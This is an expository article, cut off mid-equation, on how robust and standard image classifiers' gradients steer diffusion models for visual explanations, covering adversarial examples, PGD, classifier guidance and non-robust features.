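# Perceptually aligned gradients of robust classifiers in diffusion-guided visualization

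## How does a classifier's gradient steer a diffusion model?

An image classifier, now usually a neural network, takes an image and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list. It is hard to find out what in an image affects these probabilities, because people can't interpret the network's millions of parameters individually. One family of methods instead changes an image so that the probability of a chosen class rises, then lets a person look at what changed. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic image in many small steps, can keep these changes natural-looking. The classifier's gradient provides the direction of change.

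How well this works depends on how the classifier was trained. The gradient of a *standard classifier* tends to add fine noise that raises the class probability but means nothing to a viewer. An *adversarially robust classifier*, trained to keep its answer under small worst-case changes to the image, has gradients that tend to add features people associate with the class, such as stripes for a zebra. Researchers call such gradients *perceptually aligned*. The difference matters because most classifiers in use are standard, so the *target classifier*, whose behaviour the picture should explain, usually is too.

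### The input gradient

Training a network means computing how its error changes with each weight and adjusting the weights. The input gradient is computed by the same method, but the weights stay fixed and the derivatives measure how a class score changes with each colour value of each pixel. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the gradient is an image-sized array of 150,528 derivatives.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explained the array through a simple case. If the score of class $c$ were linear in the image $x$,

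$$S_c(x) = w_c^{T}x + b_c,$$

the weights $w_c$ would show directly how much each pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $x_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function, and the weights of that function are the input gradient:

$$S_c(x) \approx w^{T}x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

Large entries of $w$ mark the pixels where a small change affects the score most. One backward pass through the network computes every entry. Plotting the entries' absolute values gives a saliency map, which shows where the sensitive pixels are. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still presents saliency maps this way and warns that the raw maps tend to be noisy.

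A saliency map discards the sign of each gradient entry, but that sign shows whether to brighten or darken the pixel to raise the class score. Following the signed gradient is the simplest way to find out what a classifier responds to, because it needs only the classifier. The linear approximation holds only near the current image, so one takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and maximised $S_c(x) - \lambda\lVert x\rVert_2^2$, where the second term keeps pixel values from growing without limit. The resulting images each combined several aspects of a class's appearance.

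They made one choice that bears on everything later. They raised the raw score $S_c$ and left the probability alone, because a probability can also rise when the scores of all the other classes fall. In symbols, for the usual softmax output,

$$\nabla_x \log p(y\mid x) = \nabla_x S_y(x) - \sum_c p(c\mid x)\,\nabla_x S_c(x).$$

When they tried to maximise the probability, the results were "not visually prominent". Diffusion guidance nevertheless uses the log-probability because of Bayes' rule.

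### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used gradients to look for the small change to a correctly classified image that would most increase the network's error. They found changes that people could hardly perceive but that made the network misclassify the image. The same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on a different subset of the data. An image altered in this way is called an *adversarial example*. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines it as an input $\tilde{x}$ at a very small distance $\lVert x - \tilde{x}\rVert$ from a natural image $x$, for which the network's output is wrong.

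Early explanations blamed the networks' nonlinearity and overfitting. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued for the opposite cause, that networks behave too much like linear functions, so that many tiny pixel changes in the right direction add up to a large change in the output. Their view led to a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. It moves every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient of the loss $L$ (the training error on that image, with true label $y$ and network weights $\theta$):

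$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, worked with the repeated version, *projected gradient descent* or PGD. First one fixes a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes, for instance all those that alter no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. Then one takes steps of size $\alpha$, and after each step the projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the nearest point inside the allowed set:

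$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)\Big).$$

An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer changes the pixels to raise the probability of that class. Visualisation uses the same computation, gradient ascent on the pixels towards a chosen class, but the change has to be visible to help explain the classifier, whereas an attacker wants it to go unnoticed.

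PGD is also the core of the standard defence. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of *adversarial training* as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the loss under the worst allowed change to each training image, and the outer minimum is taken over the network's weights. In practice, one attacks each batch of training images with PGD and trains on the attacked images with their correct labels. PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, but Mądry and colleagues found evidence that it comes close. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were tightly clustered, without extreme outliers.

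This kind of robustness is always relative to the set $\mathcal{S}$ and is rarely complete. Their best network for handwritten digits kept above 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried, while their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 46%. They found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than networks that only classify clean images.

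### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model rests on two processes. The first is fixed and destroys images. In the formulation of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, each step shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise of variance $\beta_t$. The steps combine, so one can jump from a clean image $x_0$ straight to any noise level $t$:

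$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I), \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s).$$

Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with $\beta_t$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. By the last step, the clean image has a weight below one per cent in the mixture, which is practically pure noise.

The second process runs backwards, and a neural network has to learn it. Training is simple: take an image, pick a noise level at random, add the noise, and have the network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ predict the noise that went in, with the squared error as the loss. To generate a picture one starts from noise and repeats

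$$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t,t) + \sigma_t z, \qquad \mu_\theta(x_t,t) = \frac{x_t - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}, \qquad b_t = \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}},$$

where $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise, which the very last step omits. Each step removes some of the predicted noise and adds back a smaller random amount. Large features of the picture settle first and details last.

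The predicted noise has a second meaning, and guidance depends on it. Up to a factor it is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) \approx -\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

Researchers call this gradient the score, which is different from a classifier's class score. The gradient points from a noisy image towards more probable ones, so a trained diffusion model gives the direction back towards natural images at every noise level.

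### Guidance from Bayes' rule

Such a model draws images of anything in its training data. To draw images of class $y$ one needs the gradient of $\log p(x\mid y)$ in place of that of $\log p(x)$. Bayes' rule, in logarithms, is

$$\log p(y\mid x) = \log p(x\mid y) + \log p(y) - \log p(x).$$

The term $\log p(y)$ does not depend on the image, so it vanishes on differentiation:

$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x) = \nabla_x\log p(x\mid y) - \nabla_x\log p(x).$$

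The left side is the input gradient of an ideal classifier, one that outputs the true probabilities. It equals the direction towards images of the class minus the direction towards images in general, which leaves whatever distinguishes the class. An ideal gradient would therefore be a meaningful picture by itself. This isn't guaranteed for real classifiers, because ordinary training rewards correct probabilities at the training images and doesn't directly constrain gradients.

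Moving one term across gives the recipe for generation:

$$\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y) = \nabla_x\log p(x) + \nabla_x\log p(y\mid x).$$

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, used this sum in the equation that reverses diffusion. The diffusion model provides the first term, and a separately trained classifier provides the second. This let them generate CIFAR-10 images of a chosen class with a diffusion model trained without class labels.

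Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, derived the version in common use, *classifier guidance*, for the step-by-step sampler. An unguided step draws from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Conditioning on $y$ multiplies that Gaussian by $p(y\mid x)$. If the steps are small, $\log p(y\mid x)$ is nearly linear over the region that matters, with slope $g = \nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)$, and completing the square gives

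$$-\tfrac12(x-\mu)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) + (x-\mu)^{T}g = -\tfrac12(x-\mu-\Sigma g)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu-\Sigma g) + \text{const}.$$

The result is again a Gaussian with the same covariance, its mean shifted by $\Sigma g$. With an adjustable *guidance scale* $s$, the whole method comes down to one changed line:

$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,t) + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t),\;\Sigma\big).$$

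The covariance is larger at noisy steps, so the same gradient moves the image further early on, when the large shapes are forming, than near the end.

### The guidance scale, and how to score the results

The derivation gives a guidance scale of $s=1$, but Dhariwal and Nichol found that this was too low. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the classifier gave images generated at scale 1 a probability of about 50% for the intended class, yet they did not look like that class. Raising the scale brought the probabilities close to 100% and made the images match the class. For example, guidance towards the Pembroke Welsh corgi class gave unconvincing pictures at scale 1 and recognisable corgis at scale 10.

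They compared whole sets of images using three measures common in this literature. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the distance between the distributions of internal features that Inception-V3, an existing classifier, computes for real and generated images. A lower FID is better. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region occupied by real images, and is used to measure realism. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the region occupied by generated images, and is used to measure variety. The table gives Dhariwal and Nichol's figures for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. The label-trained diffusion model in the lower rows receives the class as an input even without guidance.

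| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | none | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Label-trained | none | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Label-trained | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Label-trained | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

For the model without labels, the theoretically correct scale made FID worse than no guidance at all. In both halves of the table, strong guidance increases realism but reduces variety. Dhariwal and Nichol explained the effect by noting that $s\,\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)$ is the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x)^s$, and raising a probability to a power above 1 sharpens the distribution, so sampling concentrates on the images the classifier rates most typical. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust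 Classifier Guidance*, are more wary of scaling the gradient, citing a proof by other researchers that a scale other than 1 does not in general correspond to a valid probability density. They also repeat a suspicion that FID might improve without the images improving, because repeated steps along a classifier's gradient resemble an attack on the Inception network used to compute FID.

FID, precision and recall also don't measure how well generated images explain a classifier, because they compare those images with real ones without using the target classifier. A set of high-quality corgi images can have an excellent FID and still tell us little about which features the target classifier associates with corgis.

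### Classifiers and noisy images

The guidance formula requires $p(y\mid x_t)$, the probability of a class given a *noisy* image. A classifier trained only on photographs has no training on such inputs, which are almost pure noise at the early sampling steps. Song and colleagues and Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained new *noise-aware classifiers*, adding noise at a random level $t$ to each labelled image and training the classifier to recover the label. Some papers call such classifiers robust, but accuracy under random Gaussian noise does not bring resistance to the worst-case changes that PGD searches for.

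A noise-aware classifier serves well for generating images. For explanation it is usually beside the point, because the classifier we want to understand already exists and retraining it on noise would produce another one. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, wanted a method for any classifier, and so followed an earlier image-editing method, Blended Diffusion, in cleaning the image before the classifier receives it. Solving the noising formula for $x_0$, with the predicted noise in place of the true noise, gives the *one-step denoised estimate*:

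$$\hat{x}_0(x_t,t) = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

One then defines $p(y\mid x_t,t)$ as $p(y\mid\hat{x}_0(x_t,t))$ and differentiates with respect to $x_t$. By the chain rule, that derivative runs back through the diffusion network as well as the classifier:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid\hat{x}_0) = \left(\frac{\partial\hat{x}_0}{\partial x_t}\right)^{T}\nabla_{\hat{x}_0}\log p(y\mid\hat{x}_0).$$

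The estimate $\hat{x}_0$ is less accurate at higher noise levels. Because the network is trained on squared error, $\hat{x}_0$ is roughly the average of all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$. This average is nearly a photograph when little noise remains, but at high noise it is a smooth blur, which still differs noticeably from anything in the classifier's training data.

### Changing an image instead of drawing one

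Guidance from pure noise produces some image of the class, with whatever background, pose and lighting the random start leads to, so a viewer can't tell which parts of the picture mattered to the classifier. A *visual counterfactual explanation* starts from a given image and shows the smallest realistic change that would alter the classifier's decision, such as making it classify a horse as a zebra. If the change adds black and white stripes, the classifier has learned a sensible feature, but if the grass changes and the animal stays the same, the developer has found a fault in the classifier.

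Augustin and colleagues set three criteria for such a picture. *Validity* means that the target classifier assigns it to the chosen class with high probability. *Realism* means that it resembles a natural image as much as possible. *Closeness* means that it differs from the original only as much as the change of class requires, so the background, for example, stays the same. The original image is perfectly close and realistic, and any good picture of the other class is valid and realistic. An adversarial example is valid and extremely close, so validity and closeness are not enough without realism. Because an adversarial example can also resemble a photograph, a person still needs to inspect what has changed.

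To hold on to the original, Augustin and colleagues altered guidance in two places. They began halfway through the diffusion process, from the original image with a moderate amount of noise added, so that its overall layout survives. (This also avoids the noisiest steps, where the one-step estimate is at its poorest.) And they added a penalty for distance from the original image $x_{\text{orig}}$, so that the mean of each step becomes, in its basic form,

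$$\mu_\theta + \Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\Big[C_c\log p\big(y\mid\hat{x}_0(x_t,t)\big) - C_d\,d\big(x_{\text{orig}},\hat{x}_0(x_t,t)\big)\Big].$$

The coefficients $C_c$ and $C_d$ set the relative weights of the class term and the distance term $d$. The distance is the sum of absolute pixel differences, so penalizing it favours changes confined to few places. No fixed pair of coefficients worked across images, so the method rescales both gradients to unit length before combining them. The diffusion model had no class labels, so everything specific to the new class had to come from the classifier under study.

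This guidance fails with a standard target classifier. Augustin and colleagues guided a photograph of a ladybug towards "weevil" with the gradient of a Swin Transformer, an accurate ImageNet classifier trained without adversarial training. The classifier's probability for "weevil" rose to 0.99, but the picture still looked like the same ladybug to any human viewer. They later fixed this by also using the gradient of a second, robust classifier, through a step they call cone projection.

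## Why do the gradients of ordinary classifiers add adversarial noise?

Two problems with a classifier's gradient could explain the failure with the ladybug. First, a classifier trained only on clean photographs may respond almost at random to the noisy images of the early steps. Second, even on clean photographs, a standard classifier has *adversarial directions*, in which a change too small to see changes the class score greatly. Giving the classifier a one-step denoised estimate of the image addresses the first problem but leaves much of the adversarial noise.

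### Classifiers trained without noise

In *GradCheck*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) studied the problem of unfamiliar input on a deliberately easy dataset. Each 64-by-64-pixel image showed one of four sports balls on a white background at a random place, size and angle. The researchers trained two small classifiers of the same design, one on clean images and a noise-aware one, which they call "robust", on images from every noise level. The clean-trained classifier was right on 99.2% of clean images but only 26.65% of noisy ones, where guessing would give 25%. The noise-aware classifier reached 64.1% on noisy images, a good result given that the noisiest third show no visible structure.

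They then guided a diffusion model towards "baseball" with each classifier and compared each step's guidance vector with the previous one. Successive vectors pointed in similar directions with the noise-aware classifier, but with the clean-trained one they were almost perpendicular for most of the process, as one would expect of random vectors in 12,288 dimensions. The sampler adds fresh noise at each step, so a classifier that responds to the noise gives a new direction each time.

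Vaeth and colleagues tried two repairs: the one-step estimate and Adam, a standard optimisation rule that averages gradients over past steps and rescales them, which steadies their direction.

| Guiding classifier | One-step estimate | Adam | Classified as baseball | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-aware | no | no | 96.88% | 26.6 |
| Clean-trained | no | no | 15.63% | 126.5 |
| Clean-trained | yes | no | 39.06% | 103.3 |
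| Clean-trained | no | yes | 15.63% | 127.5 |
| Clean-trained | yes | yes | 85.94% | 24.3 |

Plain guidance by the clean-trained classifier failed even though the same classifier judged the final images. In the ladybug example, by contrast, the probability was high and only the picture was wrong. Adam alone didn't help, because averaging meaningless directions gives a steady direction that is still meaningless.

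The combined repair appeared to solve the problem completely, but only in a lenient test. Each row used 64 images, very few for FID, and the diffusion model had learned to draw only four kinds of ball, so almost any clean output would be a well-formed ball of some kind. On photographs of faces, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, found that the one-step estimate restored accuracy on noisy images but left the gradients less stable than those of a noise-aware classifier. In the ladybug experiment, Augustin and colleagues already used the one-step estimate and skipped the noisiest half of the process, so unfamiliar input can hardly be the main reason for that failure.

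### How invisible changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by the way tiny changes add up across pixels. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. Suppose that a class score is linear, $S(x)=w^{T}x$, that pixel values run from 0 to 1, and that the weights average 0.01 in absolute size. Now change every value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every pixel then contributes in the same direction:

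$$\Delta S = \frac{1}{255}\sum_i |w_i| = \frac{196{,}608 \times 0.01}{255} \approx 7.7.$$

If the other scores stay the same, raising a class's score by 7.7 multiplies its odds by more than 2,000. This would raise a probability of 0.1% to about 69% without a visible change to the image.

Random changes of the same size have little effect on the score because their contributions mostly cancel. If each value goes up or down by 1/255 at random, and all weights are exactly 0.01 in size, the score typically moves by about 0.017. The worst-case change moves it about 443 times as far, a factor equal to the square root of the number of values. A noise-aware classifier can therefore still fail under a worst-case change, because random noise barely moves its score and averaging a linear function over Gaussian noise leaves the slope unchanged.

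The argument assumes that weights stay the same size as images grow, but a network could spread the same total weight over more pixels, and then the sum would not grow. High dimension makes adversarial directions possible, but whether a network has them depends on what it has learned.

Gradient ascent will find invisible changes that raise the score where they exist, because the gradient is the direction in which the score rises most per unit of distance. The invisible change above has a Euclidean length of 1.74, while brightening a patch of 50 by 50 pixels by half the full range is a change of length 43. If both raise the score by the same amount, the gradient points almost entirely towards the invisible one.

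### Noise that carries information

It is tempting to call the added noise meaningless. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that much of it carries real information about the class which people can't perceive. For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$, they define a feature as any function $f$ from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. How furry an image looks could be such a function. A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label,

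$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0,$$

and *robustly useful* if the correlation survives the worst allowed change to each image,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0.$$

A *non-robust feature* is useful for classifying ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. Standard training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

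Their main experiment tested whether such features are enough to classify new images. They took each training image, chose another class at random, and made a small adversarial change so that a standard classifier output that class. They then relabelled the image with the new class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, since a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on this dataset in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10 it was right 63.3% of the time, against 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original data. On a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes, it was right 87.9% of the time, against 96.6%.

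Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Gabriel Goh, who found that visible traces of the new class, left in the images by the attack, can account for a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment is harder to explain this way. In that version, Ilyas and colleagues chose the new label by a fixed rule, so that, say, every dog was labelled a cat. The visible features then consistently predict the wrong class, and a classifier relying on them would do worse than chance on the real test images. The trained classifier still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

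Later work has narrowed the claim. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that some adversarial examples don't use predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of network weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) takes a middle position, arguing that some small patterns look meaningless by themselves but are entangled with visible features, while others are artefacts of the dataset.

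A simple model, which Ilyas and colleagues also analyse, shows why even the best possible classifier can have a gradient dominated by tiny features. Let the two classes be Gaussian clouds with means $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma_*$. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of $x^{T}\Sigma_*^{-1}\mu$, so its gradient points along $\Sigma_*^{-1}\mu$, whereas the line between the two classes runs along $\mu$. Suppose there are two directions of change. In the visible one the class means are $\pm1$ and the variance is 1. In the hidden one the means are only $\pm0.03$, but the variance is 0.0009. In both, the means lie two standard deviations apart, so both predict the class equally well. The gradient, however, is

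$$\Sigma_*^{-1}\mu = \left(\frac{1}{1},\ \frac{0.03}{0.0009}\right) \approx (1,\ 33).$$

The hidden direction gets 33 times the weight because a small difference matters more where images vary less. Bayes' rule implies that the gradient of an ideal classifier contains whatever distinguishes a class, but most of that gradient may be invisible.

If the ladybug's noise exploits non-robust features, the failed visualisation accurately records what the classifier responds to, but in a form nobody can read. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on such features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Diffusion guidance forces explanations to look natural, and Ilyas and colleagues add that methods which do this hide features the model really uses.

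### What training leaves open

Standard training also leaves gradients loosely constrained, because the usual cross-entropy loss depends on the predicted probabilities but not on their derivatives. The labels add to the problem. As Kawar and colleagues point out, training pushes the probability of the labelled class towards 1 and all others towards 0, so there is no reason to expect the outputs to match the true probabilities that guidance assumes, let alone their gradients.

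Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, gave a sharper version of this argument. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class score $S_c(x)$ of a classifier doesn't change its probabilities, loss or accuracy, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. But the gradient of each score changes by $\nabla g$, which can be anything. Kawar and colleagues reproduce the proof, extend it to noise-aware classifiers, and use it to argue that the gradients of ordinary classifiers are unreliable for guidance.

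The proof is correct, but it doesn't support that conclusion. Guidance follows the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x)$, and there the added term cancels:

$$\nabla S_y+\nabla g-\sum_c p(c\mid x)\big(\nabla S_c+\nabla g\big)=\nabla S_y-\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,\nabla S_c,$$

because the probabilities sum to 1. The altered classifier would steer a diffusion model exactly as the original does. The argument does apply to methods that use raw scores, such as the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated both halves on VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. After an alteration to the network that left its probabilities alone, heatmaps computed from raw scores highlighted an empty corner of the picture, while heatmaps computed from probabilities stayed the same.

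Kawar and colleagues also claim that adversarial training removes this freedom, because the attacked training images depend on the model's gradients. However, PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, where the shared term also cancels, so an adversarially trained classifier is just as free to add $g$ without affecting its training. The case for robust guidance has to rest on other grounds, such as the image-generation experiments in the same paper.

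A weaker point does survive: a function can have almost the right values everywhere and still have the wrong slopes. Add a ripple to the score of class $y$ alone,

$$r(x)=0.01\,\sin(1000\,u^{T}x),$$

where $u$ is some direction of unit length. The ripple is never higher than 0.01, so it changes $\log p(y\mid x)$ by at most 0.01, and training would barely register it. Its slope, however, reaches $0.01\times1000=10$ per unit of distance. The entire gradient in the linear example above has a length of only 4.4. For an improbable target class, then, a ripple with no practical effect on the probabilities could dominate the direction of guidance.

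Following a ripple can't raise the log-probability by more than about 0.02, because the ripple soon turns down again. Ripples waste guidance and make its direction erratic, but they can't produce a confident "weevil". That takes an adversarial direction, along which the log-probability keeps rising over some distance, like the gain of 7.7 over a length of 1.74. Ordinary training allows these slopes too, because training images are so far apart. Two photographs whose pixel values typically differ by a quarter of the brightness range are about 111 units apart, and the loss doesn't depend on the score between them.

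Noise-aware training affects the ripple and the steady linear slope very differently. Averaging over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of just 0.01 multiplies the ripple by $e^{-50}$, effectively removing it, but leaves the slope unchanged.

None of this proves that trained networks contain steep ripples. Srinivas and Fleuret were puzzled that the gradients of ordinary networks have as much structure as they do, since training constrains them so little.

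### The way back through the denoiser

With the one-step estimate, the chain rule multiplies the classifier's gradient by the transpose of the denoiser's Jacobian $\partial\hat{x}_0/\partial x_t$, the matrix of derivatives of the clean estimate with respect to the noisy image. For an ideal denoiser this matrix has a simple meaning. The estimate $\hat{x}_0$ is then the average of all clean images that could lie behind $x_t$, weighted by their probability. From the noising formula, that probability is

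$$p(x_0\mid x_t)\ \propto\ p(x_0)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bar\alpha_t\lVert x_0\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}+\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0^{T}x_t\right).$$

The noisy image enters only through the last term. Differentiating the average of such a distribution with respect to $x_t$ gives its covariance, times the constant in front:

$$\frac{\partial\hat{x}_0}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\operatorname{Cov}[x_0\mid x_t].$$

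Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) use this proportionality in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*. It means that the denoiser filters the classifier's gradient, keeping directions in which the possible clean images differ a lot and removing those in which they all agree. For example, if no photograph contains a certain fine checkerboard, the possible clean images don't vary along it, and an ideal denoiser would remove it from the gradient completely.

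How strongly the filter acts depends on the noise level. For a direction in which clean images vary like a Gaussian with variance $\lambda$, the formula works out to a factor of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\lambda}{1-\bar\alpha_t+\bar\alpha_t\lambda}.$$

Applied to the two-direction example, with the variances within each class, it gives the following components.

| | Visible direction | Hidden direction |
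|---|---|---|
| Classifier's gradient | 1 | 33 |
| After the denoiser, much noise ($\bar\alpha_t=0.5$) | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| After the denoiser, little noise ($\bar\alpha_t=0.999$) | 1.0 | 16 |

At high noise the filter reverses the proportions, and the visible feature dominates. Near the end of sampling, the hidden direction is again 16 times stronger, because its natural variation is now about as large as the remaining noise. This is unavoidable, since the last steps have to draw fur, grain and other fine texture, and a denoiser that blocked all small patterns couldn't do that. Non-robust features are also small patterns that occur in photographs, so the filter lets them through.

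Real denoisers are also imperfect filters. A diffusion network learns to predict noise with a small squared error, which constrains its derivatives no better than cross-entropy constrains a classifier's. Its Jacobian only approximates the covariance, and the errors can let through directions that an ideal denoiser would block. Guidance can make this worse by moving $x_t$ away from the noisy images the network was trained on. Some methods don't use this filter at all. For example, Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion, which Shen and colleagues include in their comparison, takes the gradient at the clean estimate and skips the denoiser's derivative. One version adds an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, to keep the result natural.

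The one-step estimate also averages in the wrong order. The correct probability $p(y\mid x_t)$ is the average of the classifier's probabilities over all possible clean images, but the estimate averages the images first and then classifies the result. Averaging the probabilities over many images would smooth out much of the classifier's erratic behaviour, whereas classifying a single blurred image does not.

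### Reaching the class without drawing it

Shen and colleagues guided an ImageNet diffusion model towards "indigo bird" with the one-step estimate and a ResNet-50, a common standard classifier. The classifier's loss went up and down during the noisy steps and then fell quickly. It ended as low as the loss on 100 real photographs of indigo birds, both in a run that produced the bird and in one that produced no bird. They also proved, under smoothness assumptions, that guidance steps at low noise reduce this loss. This doesn't guarantee that the picture improves, because adversarial directions reduce the loss too. They call gradients that point in such directions *misaligned*.

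To measure how common the problem is, they evaluated 1,000 guided images with a second, adversarially robust ResNet-50, reasoning that noise aimed at the standard classifier would not fool it.

| Images guided by | Loss on standard ResNet-50 | Loss on robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 5.91 | 6.17 |
| Standard ResNet-50 with random augmentation | 5.91 | 5.98 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 5.93 | 5.93 |
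| (real images) | 5.91 | 5.93 |

Images guided by the standard classifier score as well as real ones on that classifier's own loss, but worse on the robust classifier's. The size of the gap is hard to judge from these figures, because losses near 6 are far too high for an accurate classifier on real images. Applying the softmax twice could explain them. With 1,000 classes, the loss would then range from 5.91, when the classifier gives the correct class a probability of one, to 6.91, when it gives that class a probability of zero. If that is what happened, the robust classifier still gave the intended class an average probability of about three quarters on those images, and the standard classifier's guidance failed in a minority of cases or partly failed in many.

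Random augmentation, in the second row, averages the gradient over ten copies of the clean estimate that have been shifted, resized, recoloured or had pieces cut out. Patterns that depend on exact pixel positions tend to cancel in the average. This closed most of the gap, but Shen and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the paper that adversarial gradients can't be fully eliminated without further training.

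Shen and colleagues also compared classifiers without a diffusion model, by taking 1,000 gradient steps from a random background. The standard ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable, while a noise-aware classifier produced pictures that resembled the target, a cock or a goldfinch. They attribute the difference to smoothing. If a loss never exceeds $C$, the slope of its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_t$ can't exceed $C\sqrt{2/(\pi\sigma_t^2)}$. This limit becomes much looser as the noise falls. For $C=10$, it rises from 16 at $\sigma_t=0.5$ to about 800 at $\sigma_t=0.01$. Smoothing therefore does little to limit even a noise-aware classifier's gradients in the late steps, when the denoiser's filter is also at its weakest.

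Adversarial noise can distort the evaluation as well as the pictures. Kawar and colleagues report that Ho and Salimans, who devised classifier-free guidance, suspected that classifier guidance resembles an attack on the Inception network used to compute FID. The sampler never uses Inception's gradient, so the attack would have to transfer from the guiding classifier. This is plausible, since adversarial examples often transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues explain this by different networks learning the same non-robust features, and found that the network designs that learned best from their relabelled images were also the most susceptible to transferred attacks. Guidance could then improve FID by adding invisible patterns that Inception responds to. This possibility is a reason to distrust small improvements in FID, though it doesn't establish that any particular one is spurious.

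### Weak and strong guidance

With a standard classifier, weak guidance tends to leave the picture almost unchanged. The guidance gradient can be written as

$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c\ne y}p(c\mid x)\,\big(\nabla_x S_y-\nabla_x S_c\big),$$

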